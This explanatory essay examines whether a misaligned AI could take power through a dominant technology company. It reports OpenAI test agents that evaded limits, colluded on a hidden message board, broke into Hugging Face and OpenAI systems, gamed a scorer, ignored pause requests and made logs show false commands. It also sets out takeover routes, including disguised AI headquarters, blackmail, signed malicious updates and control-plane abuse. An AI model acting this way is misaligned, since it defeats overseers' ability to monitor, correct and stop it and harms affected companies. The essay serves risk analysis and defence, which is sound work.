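# Could a misaligned AI take power through a dominant technology company?

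## What would it mean for an AI to use a company as its base?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take power from people and keep it. A large technology company is one possible starting point. Published accounts often involve others, such as new weapons, mass hacking or the capture of a government. A few large technology companies run the data centres, operating systems, messaging services, card networks and satellite links that people and governments in most countries use every day. An AI in charge of one of these companies would begin with computers, money, staff, a legal identity and connections to many homes and offices. However, it would have no army, and the company's buildings would be in countries whose governments can regulate the company, seize it or break it up.

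Whether an AI in that position could overpower everyone else without first controlling a state is an open question. There is no case to study, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence: published arguments and scenarios, incidents with today's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), outages, deliberate withdrawals of service, and past fights between companies and states.

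### The terms

An AI system is aligned with someone if it pursues the objectives that person intends, and misaligned if it pursues others, which is roughly the definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). A discussion of takeover needs a slightly stronger definition, because plenty of software does things its makers did not intend and nobody minds much. Here, a misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. It need not be conscious or hostile. People may also still control it, since Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned system in check. A misaligned AI could therefore work inside a company without running it.

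Disempowerment means that people and their governments lastingly lose the ability to decide what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way to regain it. Under this definition, people could be disempowered and still be alive, numerous and even rich. Handing a task to a machine, however important the task, does not count as long as people can take it back.

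A company becomes an AI's base when the AI uses the company's computers, money, staff and legal standing to gain further power. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, rents out computing, storage and software from its own data centres. A platform is a service through which many people or firms reach each other, such as an app store, a social network or a card network. Many large companies run both cloud services and platforms.

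The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, even if they combine. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds two cautions. First, the advantage is relative, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Second, domination may be much harder than threatening destruction. The second caution applies to technology companies, because a firm that could stop a country's banks from working might still be unable to govern the country.

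### Whose goals does the company serve?

The phrase "a company with too much power" can describe three quite different situations. In the most familiar one, people run a very large company for ordinary commercial reasons. It lobbies, sets terms for its suppliers and sometimes gets its way with ministers. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP, while the largest national economy accounts for up to a quarter. No company is therefore close to matching a great power on money alone, but the comparison probably understates what a cloud provider could do, because income is a poor measure of how much others depend on a firm.

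In another scenario, the AI is obedient and the danger comes from the ambitious executive it obeys. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a longer report, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that could replace those people would remove that check. The summary describes AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that each generation builds into the next, and a few people with sole access to the most capable models. 80,000 Hours describes a similar scenario with a fictional company, Apex AI, which secures three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. Apex AI also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, its executives and those of a second firm are steering the council by using their AI systems to draft proposals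 and filter the information it receives.

An AI uses a company as its base when it pursues its own goals through the company, whatever the people in charge want. In the published scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain gradually becomes a "corporation of AIs" under a shrinking number of human managers who matter less and less. Its model Agent-4 pretends to comply with them while working against them. The managers are still there, and the firm may look much the same from outside.

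*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause. Under its scheme, an executive's power grab is misuse, and an AI's own power grab is misalignment. The remaining category, systemic risk, covers harms that no single actor intended. The difference between misuse and misalignment also determines who loses power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could be disempowered without misalignment. On this view, obedient AI would leave at least some humans in power.

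In practice the line can blur. In the discussion beneath *AI-enabled coups*, one participant asks how to classify a coup after which the AIs are almost certain to prevail, but find it convenient for now to work through a human leader who believes he is in charge. A workable test is whose goals would win if the leader's and the AI's conflicted, and by that test the coup counts as the AI's. Another comment in the same exchange suggests that an executive's plot might turn into an AI's because he has to trust his AI systems to seize power for him, and he cannot easily have people monitor them when most people oppose what he is doing.

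Much of the published analysis concerns the executive, and a good deal of it also applies to an AI. How an AI workforce could replace staff, and how much a small group could then do, does not depend on where the goals came from. Two parts of the analysis apply less well. First, an executive starts with lawful authority over the company, which an AI would have to acquire. Second, in the executive's case, someone deliberately plants the secret loyalties in the AI systems. *AI-enabled coups* cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These demonstrations show that a hidden goal is possible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one would arise when nobody was trying to plant it.

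### The general case: AIs without bodies

The claim about companies builds on an older and broader claim that AI could defeat humanity without bodies or a country of its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He sets aside why AI systems would attack people and asks who would win if they did, assuming that they coordinate and that each is about as capable as a skilled human working remotely.

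Karnofsky argues that whoever trains the first human-level AI system will already own enough hardware to run a great many copies, because training a system takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing these gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The training hardware could run some 300 million copies for a year each, which is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run, and their numbers might reach billions.

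Karnofsky grants that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but suggests they could get around it by establishing an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safe from shutdown. They might recruit or blackmail human allies to rent it for them, or threaten the chief executives of companies that run many AIs. Or they might exploit security holes and use a company's own servers as the headquarters, with "fakery" that makes every system appear to be working on the company's business. From there they would build or capture enough military equipment, or break into enough of the world's computers, to win.

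He argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments, which others say would keep any one of them from dominating, is no help if the AIs side with one another. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, where people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance.

A dominant technology company would make an unusually good headquarters for a misaligned AI. Karnofsky notes that authorities would struggle to spot the danger in a site that officially belonged to humans, as a listed company with real customers clearly does. But the company's locations are well known, and Karnofsky also considers the risk to the AIs that humans would attack the few sites holding most of the servers. A cloud provider's business depends on such sites.

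Karnofsky makes a fair case that an AI could be dangerous without a body. But the number of AIs is weaker evidence of their power than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki call the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability, since copies may share the same flaws, coordinate unreliably, and lack the local information, tools and permissions that useful work requires. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that AIs across the world would act together, and one company's AI might have no such allies. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs use the company to prepare, then take power with weapons or by controlling nearly everyone's machines. He does not claim that they could take power through the company's ordinary business alone.

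### Five conditions

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, warn against overlooking such gaps. They consider the concentration of power in a few organisations as one possible route to disaster, and conclude: "Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment." Someone who claims otherwise has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. They hold that every step in a route to catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole.

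Applied to an AI with a company for a base, that rule yields five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The AI gains control of the company.
2. The company reaches most countries.
3. That reach can compel governments, or replace them.
4. The company survives what governments do to it.
5. The result is lasting and worldwide.

Because all five conditions must hold, their combined probability can be much lower than that of any one of them. If each had a 50 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent; at 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions are not independent. An AI clever enough to capture a company unnoticed, for example, is probably better than most at keeping it. If one condition fails, that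 rules out only this route to power, and an AI might still use a company to gain control of a state.

To control a company, an AI has to direct its money, staff and machines without the knowledge of the people formally in charge, or over their objections, not just misbehave on its servers. The evidence so far concerns properties that could lead to loss of control, rather than an AI controlling a company. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, while the two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves had conflicting results. No study scored high on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier,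 so the review may well understate what newer ones can do.

A company's reach depends on how many governments and economies rely on it for something they could not quickly replace. Customer numbers are not enough to measure this, because a company can have users nearly everywhere and still matter little in countries that have their own alternatives.

Compulsion is the easiest part to overstate. A failure that grounds aircraft and closes shops is evidence of harm but not of obedience. The evidence has to show governments giving up something they would otherwise have kept, or losing the ability to govern at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) would set a lower bar. It argues that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control even if no AI gains it. That may be right, and the AI would then not need to rule anyone. But governments that lose control in a crisis can rebuild afterwards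 unless something prevents them, so it would still have to be shown that the loss would last.

Governments can pass laws, arrest managers, cut the power and take over data centres. The company has to keep working, and stay under the AI's control, long enough for its pressure on those governments to take effect. The most important government is likely to be that of the home state, the country whose law governs the headquarters and the senior staff.

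The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as any situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for responding to such incidents on the difference between those two. Disempowerment requires that regaining control be impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible; there has to be a reason why it would remain so. Disempowerment must also be worldwide, and 80,000 Hours observes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. An AI that had won every conflict with one state would still have to deal with the others.

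## How could a misaligned AI come to control such a company?

An AI could control a company in three senses. It might control the company's systems, and so be able to change the software and machines the business runs on. It might control the company's decisions, such as what to build, whom to employ and which customers to serve. Or it might have legal control, the right to appoint and dismiss the people in charge, which normally belongs to the shareholders and the board they elect. An AI could have one kind of control without the others, and the evidence differs considerably between them.

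### What the AI would need

To control the company's systems, the AI would need permissions to edit the company's code, run the result on machines that serve customers, and create or delete accounts. At a cloud provider, the most valuable permissions cover the control plane, the software the provider uses to create, change, lock and delete customers' systems. Companies already give AI agents some permissions, because an agent that cannot change anything is of little use, so a misaligned AI might start with legitimate access and gradually widen it. However, staff who notice can cancel its credentials, restore older software or, as a last resort, disconnect the machines.

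A misaligned AI could control a company's decisions without hacking anything if managers follow its advice. A manager who has an AI summarise reports, rank options and draft replies lets it choose much of what she sees. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who described his new way of working as "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". Relying on an AI in this way is fine if its advice is good, but a misaligned AI could also give good advice for years. Nobody would learn whether the managers or the AI were really making the decisions until the AI recommended something that the managers would refuse if they understood it.

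Company law makes direct legal control by an AI very difficult. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being. German law requires the same of everyone on a stock corporation's management board, and British law requires at least one human director. Software is not a legal person in any of these places, so it cannot own shares in its own name. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company, a more flexible kind of firm, could bind itself to do whatever a program decides and continue after its last human member leaves. Other lawyers dispute this, and even if he is right, the arrangement would not put a listed company with thousands of shareholders under its software's control.

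An AI could control a company without a seat on the board if the board approved whatever the managers proposed and the shareholders did not object. Shareholders rarely object while profits are rising. At a company like Meta, whose founder holds most of the votes, the AI might need to satisfy only one person.

Legal control still matters, because courts, banks and the police will side with the directors if they try to take the company back. An AI that ran the systems and guided the managers would therefore keep its position only if nobody with legal authority tried to remove it, or if orders to remove it had no effect. A board can order a shutdown, but the order may be hard to carry out if the only staff who understand the systems work through the AI.

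Stix and colleagues describe how an AI might gain this sort of position from inside the company that developed it. They define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to its developer, and they expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first and perhaps never released. In their main loss-of-control scenario, a company automates its AI research with a system that, unknown to the company, is "scheming", meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The AI may replace some of the safety researchers, and it gains access and computing power through its assigned work.

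This is a scenario, not a finding, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about what companies do internally. In 2025, they found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They recommended testing for scheming before a system goes into internal use, restricting who may use it and for what, and creating a separate board and team to oversee it. They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read to cover internal use in most of them.

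### How much work companies already give to AI

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is different from deciding what to merge, and people still do much of the checking. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that human review has become the bottleneck. A company in that position has an obvious reason to let AI do more of the reviewing.

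In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure of AI's role in its AI research and development. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

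Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic stated that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. "Led" therefore means less here than it usually does, since a person still sets the task and can stop it. Anthropic compiled all of these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages.

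The number of agents may matter more than the percentages. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic said that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a human each week. The monitoring is extensive, but most of it is AI checking AI, so adding more monitors would not help much if they shared the agents' faults.

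The danger can also begin before AI is fully autonomous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the research-automation section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

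Anthropic and OpenAI do not run the world's cloud services or card networks, so their figures may be a poor guide to companies that do. But Google, which runs a large cloud business, was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues. These figures show that the access an AI would need to control the systems is becoming a normal part of its work, though they do not show an AI controlling a company.

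### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The two fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Agents running a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release were mainly responsible for the break-in, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

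OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. They then returned to OpenAI's own network, where by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI said none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

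OpenAI was slow to understand what the agents were doing. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. When heavy agent traffic caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board. Their repairs accidentally wiped it, and by 8 July agents had built another. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 68 days after the first note.

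Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot several warnings and to act on them. OpenAI already had monitors that read the agents' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

METR thought that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly to find out how the exercise was scored, and less to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and expected an automated scorer to reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, although it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check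 the agents expected, and their efforts did not improve their scores. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents sought administrator rights at two companies in pursuit of a very narrow goal, and neither account suggests that they wanted to run OpenAI. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. An AI with a larger goal would have at least as much reason to seek such access.

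The incident also bears on Karnofsky's assumption, in his argument about AIs without bodies, that AI systems would act together. These agents were never meant to communicate, yet they divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

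The agents' cooperation had limits. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The agents were also copies of a small number of models and had nearly identical tasks, which makes cooperation much easier than it would be between the AIs of rival firms.

METR found that AI agents had developed a way to make the log show one command while a different one ran, which could mislead anyone who relies on such records to find out what an AI has done. It found signs of this in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the cases it saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. By 13 July the agents had found no way to rewrite older entries. METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated cases.

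METR's inquiry was independent but narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR reported no important undisclosed redactions. Their remit did not include the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. The investigators had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to classify the transcripts.

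Once OpenAI knew, it had no trouble acting. It stopped the tests, locked away the research model, delayed its largest training runs and required monitoring when its more capable models use tools. The agents could not prevent any of this.

### The Amazon coding agent

The second incident was far smaller, but it happened at the kind of company in question. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption involving AI tools.

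Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. A Reuters report carried by The Standard places that region in mainland China. Storage, computing and databases kept working, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

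The two sides disagree more about who was to blame than about what happened. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change. In a copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees say that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. In both disruptions, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

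A similar argument followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that AI was not the cause. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Amazon holds the records.

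Who was at fault matters little to the question of takeover, because on either account a person gave an AI agent enough authority to disrupt a live service. Nothing suggests that Kiro was seriously misaligned; human engineers also delete and rebuild faulty systems. The agent also did not have unrestricted access across the company. A much worse AWS outage two months earlier, which took many customers offline for 15 hours, was not among the disruptions that employees blamed on AI tools.

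### From an incident to lasting control

OpenAI's agents came closer than Kiro to controlling a company's systems, but they held only one research cluster, and only for a short time. They controlled none of the company's decisions, and its legal control was never in question. To use a company as a base, an AI would have to keep its access for months or years, through software updates, staff changes and the replacement of its own model by a newer one. It would probably have to either influence how the company trains the next model or leave instructions that the next model will follow. The second message board is only modest evidence that agents could do this. The first board appeared during training runs and the second during the hacking exercises, so the practice continued after the records were lost. But OpenAI thinks the models picked up the practice from being trained to work in teams,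 which is different from one group of agents carrying on another's plan.

Many people would also have to miss what the AI was doing. Security staff look for unusual access. Engineers notice when a system behaves in ways nobody designed, and finance staff ask why the company is paying for computing that no product uses. External auditors check the accounts against invoices and bank records, including some the company does not hold. Customers complain when something breaks. Rival firms study the company's products, hire its former employees and would profit from exposing what was happening. The OpenAI agents did a poor job of avoiding notice. They caused an outage and then broke into another company, which detected them and told the public.

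These observers may not be fully reliable. OpenAI's staff saw some of the evidence in May, but the right people did not grasp its significance. Finance staff and auditors increasingly work from records that software produces, and the agents' experiments with false logs show how such records might mislead them. Rivals may use the same AI models, or models with similar flaws. The evidence is also biased, because incidents become public only if somebody notices them.

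AI companies have begun to allow more outside scrutiny. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports of unauthorised AI behaviour, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These measures make it harder for a misaligned AI to secretly control the companies that adopt them, but they do less to prevent this at a cloud provider that buys its AI from another company and admits no evaluators.

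An AI might gain control of a company's decisions without secrecy. If its advice is usually right, managers may openly give it more authority each year, with the board's approval. Auditors would find nothing wrong, and rivals would probably copy the arrangement. The AI would be in control only if the managers could no longer overrule it, which they might not discover until they tried. This route seems more plausible than a long campaign of hacking and concealment, although it is slower and the AI would have to behave well enough throughout to keep the managers' trust.

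A company can at least test whether its agents will stop when told to. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents did together. A drill for managers is harder to devise, as they would have to show that they could reject the AI's advice and still run the company.

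## What do these companies control, and in how many countries?

An AI that took control of a technology company would gain only the powers the company already had, which differ by industry. Visa can refuse payments and Meta can hide news stories, but neither can shut down a hospital's servers. The countries each company reaches also vary, and the largest gaps in coverage are usually China and Russia.

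### Cloud computing

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports an estimate by the analyst firm Synergy Research Group that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26 per cent of this, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Oracle and China's Alibaba came next, with 4 per cent each.

Spending is only a rough guide to dependence. According to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), AI services now make up about a third of this market. A start-up training a chatbot may well spend more than a national tax office, even though the tax office's failure would do far more harm. Many organisations still run their own machines. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate from the research firm Omdia that the cloud handled 36 per cent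 of computing workloads in 2025, the same share as computers on customers' own premises.

Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services in mainland China, but Chinese partners operate them, and most customers there use domestic providers such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Both American companies stopped taking new Russian customers in 2022, and Russian providers such as Yandex have filled much of the gap.

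A cloud provider's most powerful asset is its control plane. When a bank wants another server, it sends a request to this software, which checks that the account is allowed one, finds spare hardware, starts the server and connects it to storage and a network. Other systems, which engineers call the data plane, then do the bank's work. AWS advises customers to design services that keep running if the control plane fails, but such a design doesn't protect against a valid command to delete the servers.

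With full authority over the control plane, an AI could copy a customer's disks and read anything the customer had not encrypted. It could suspend the account, locking out the customer's staff. It could change what the customer's users see by sending them to a different server. It could also install software on new machines by altering the standard template customers use to start them. Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* notes that providers centrally control the design, testing and maintenance of their hardware and software, which is much of the reason the cloud is cheap and reliable. This central control also means that a few internal systems reach many customers.

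Providers divide up their clouds. AWS runs its Chinese regions, its US government regions and its new European "sovereign" cloud separately from its main commercial cloud, each with its own accounts and permissions. An AI would have to get into each of them.

### Operating systems and the update channel

Google's Android ran on about 72 per cent of the world's smartphones in 2025 and Apple's iOS on most of the rest, according to StatCounter, which estimates shares from website visits. Microsoft's Windows ran on around 70 per cent of desktop and laptop computers.

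The Android figure exaggerates Google's control. Anyone can use Android's basic code, and manufacturers in China sell phones there with their own versions and without Google's app store. Huawei has replaced Android with its own system, HarmonyOS. But iPhones and Windows computers are still common in China. They are also common in Russia, although Apple and Microsoft suspended sales in Russia in 2022. Both countries are therefore more exposed to American operating systems than to American cloud services.

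A company that makes an operating system can install software on devices it has already sold, through what is called the update channel. The device regularly checks the company's servers for a newer version, downloads any it finds and verifies its digital signature, a code that only someone with the company's secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the device installs the update, which can then read files, record what the user types or stop the device from starting. The signature check blocks updates from anyone without the key, but it doesn't block a harmful update that the company has signed.

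Russian intelligence used this method against customers of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. In 2020, about 18,000 organisations installed an update in which the hackers had hidden a backdoor. The hackers used it against a much smaller number, including nine American federal agencies, and nobody noticed for most of the year. They had to break into SolarWinds first, a step that an AI already in control of the signing process could skip.

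Apple sends updates directly to iPhones. Most Android updates go through manufacturers such as Samsung, though Google can directly update a package of background software on most Android phones outside China. Large organisations often test Windows updates before installing them, and companies usually release updates to a small share of devices first. These precautions catch an update that fails immediately but are much less likely to catch one that behaves normally for six months.

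### Messaging, cards and satellites

Meta says more than 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in late 2025, and WhatsApp alone has over 3 billion monthly users. X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, according to a company filing reported by Social Media Today. China blocks all of these, and its main messaging app, Tencent's WeChat, has about 1.4 billion users. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022 and has since restricted WhatsApp while promoting a domestic app called Max.

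These companies can close an account, read any unencrypted message and decide which posts people see first. Users rarely notice when the order changes, because each user sees a different selection of posts.

A card network has narrower powers. When someone pays in a shop, the shop's bank sends a request over the network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it. The network then calculates what the banks owe each other. The network sees the amount and the shop, and can refuse to carry the request, but it does not hold the customer's money.

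Visa and Mastercard each operate in more than 200 countries and territories, and Visa alone handled about 257 billion transactions in the year to September 2025. The European Central Bank found that international networks, mainly these two, carried 61 per cent of card payments in the euro area in 2022, and that 13 of the area's 20 countries had no card network of their own. China's UnionPay carries roughly a third of the world's card purchases, nearly all of them in China, according to the Nilson Report, a trade publication. Russia has processed its domestic card payments on a state-owned system since 2015. India and Brazil still use Visa and Mastercard, but people there make huge numbers of everyday payments through domestic instant-transfer systems.

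SpaceX's Starlink is far ahead in satellite internet. *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026) reports that it had 13.6 million consumer subscribers at the end of September 2026, about 11,100 satellites, and coverage in 174 countries or markets. Neither China nor Russia has licensed it, and China is launching networks of its own. SpaceX can disable a single terminal or refuse service across a whole area.

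Starlink's subscribers still make up less than 1 per cent of the world's fixed broadband connections, but the service is more important than that share suggests, because ships, aircraft, remote regions and armies often have no good alternative. Rivals may also need SpaceX's rockets to launch their satellites. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports SpaceX's own estimate that it has launched more than 80 per cent of all mass sent into orbit each year since 2023.

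### What customers can keep from the company

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cloud providers normally encrypt the data they store, but by default they also hold the keys, so the encryption protects customers against thieves more than against the provider. If customers keep the keys on their own equipment instead, the provider cannot read the stored data. But computers generally have to unscramble data before using it, which can expose it to the provider. Some processors can shield data while they work on it, but customers then have to trust the processor's design, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections.

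WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. Meta cannot read a WhatsApp message in transit, although it can see who contacted whom and when. But Meta writes the app, and a new version could copy messages before encrypting them. The protection therefore depends on who controls the app's updates. Outside experts examine popular apps and might discover the change, but probably not before many people had installed it.

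A ministry that encrypts its files and holds its own keys can keep them secret from a hostile provider, but the provider can still delete them or shut down the service. To keep working, the ministry needs copies stored elsewhere and staff who have practised working from them.

The hardest systems to reach are offline. Some military and industrial networks have no internet connection, so nobody can send them a command from a company's headquarters. Their owners still have to bring in updates, often on a disk. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, got into an offline plant, but the attackers had to prepare its instructions in advance because they could not direct it once it was inside.

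The Atlantic Council complains that policy debates often focus on limiting what cloud providers can see, when they should focus on keeping attackers out. That is good advice if the provider is trustworthy. But if a misaligned AI controlled the provider, the provider would be the attacker, and customer-held encryption keys, which can seem overcautious, would be among the few defences left.

### Who can switch off whom

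The companies that develop the most capable AI systems mostly do not own the computers that run them. An AI that controlled such a developer would therefore not control the cloud computers it ran on, and their owner could switch them off. The table lists the main arrangements the companies have announced.

| AI developer | Main sources of computing | Ties of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave | Microsoft held about 27 per cent in October 2025 |
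| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Amazon and Google hold minority stakes |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX owns it |
| Meta | Mostly its own, with some rented | Develops AI in-house |

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how quickly a supplier could cut off a customer's computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, describes a basic term of 180 days, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, and adds that SpaceX might need the computers back. Under either version of the terms, SpaceX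 could lawfully withdraw the computers within months, and it could physically disconnect them at once.

SpaceX would lose revenue by doing so. Its AI division had revenue of about $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and three months of Anthropic's payments at the full rate would be $3.75 billion, or about half. Anthropic rents from several suppliers, so it could also move some of its work to the others. A developer that rented from only one supplier would be much easier to stop.

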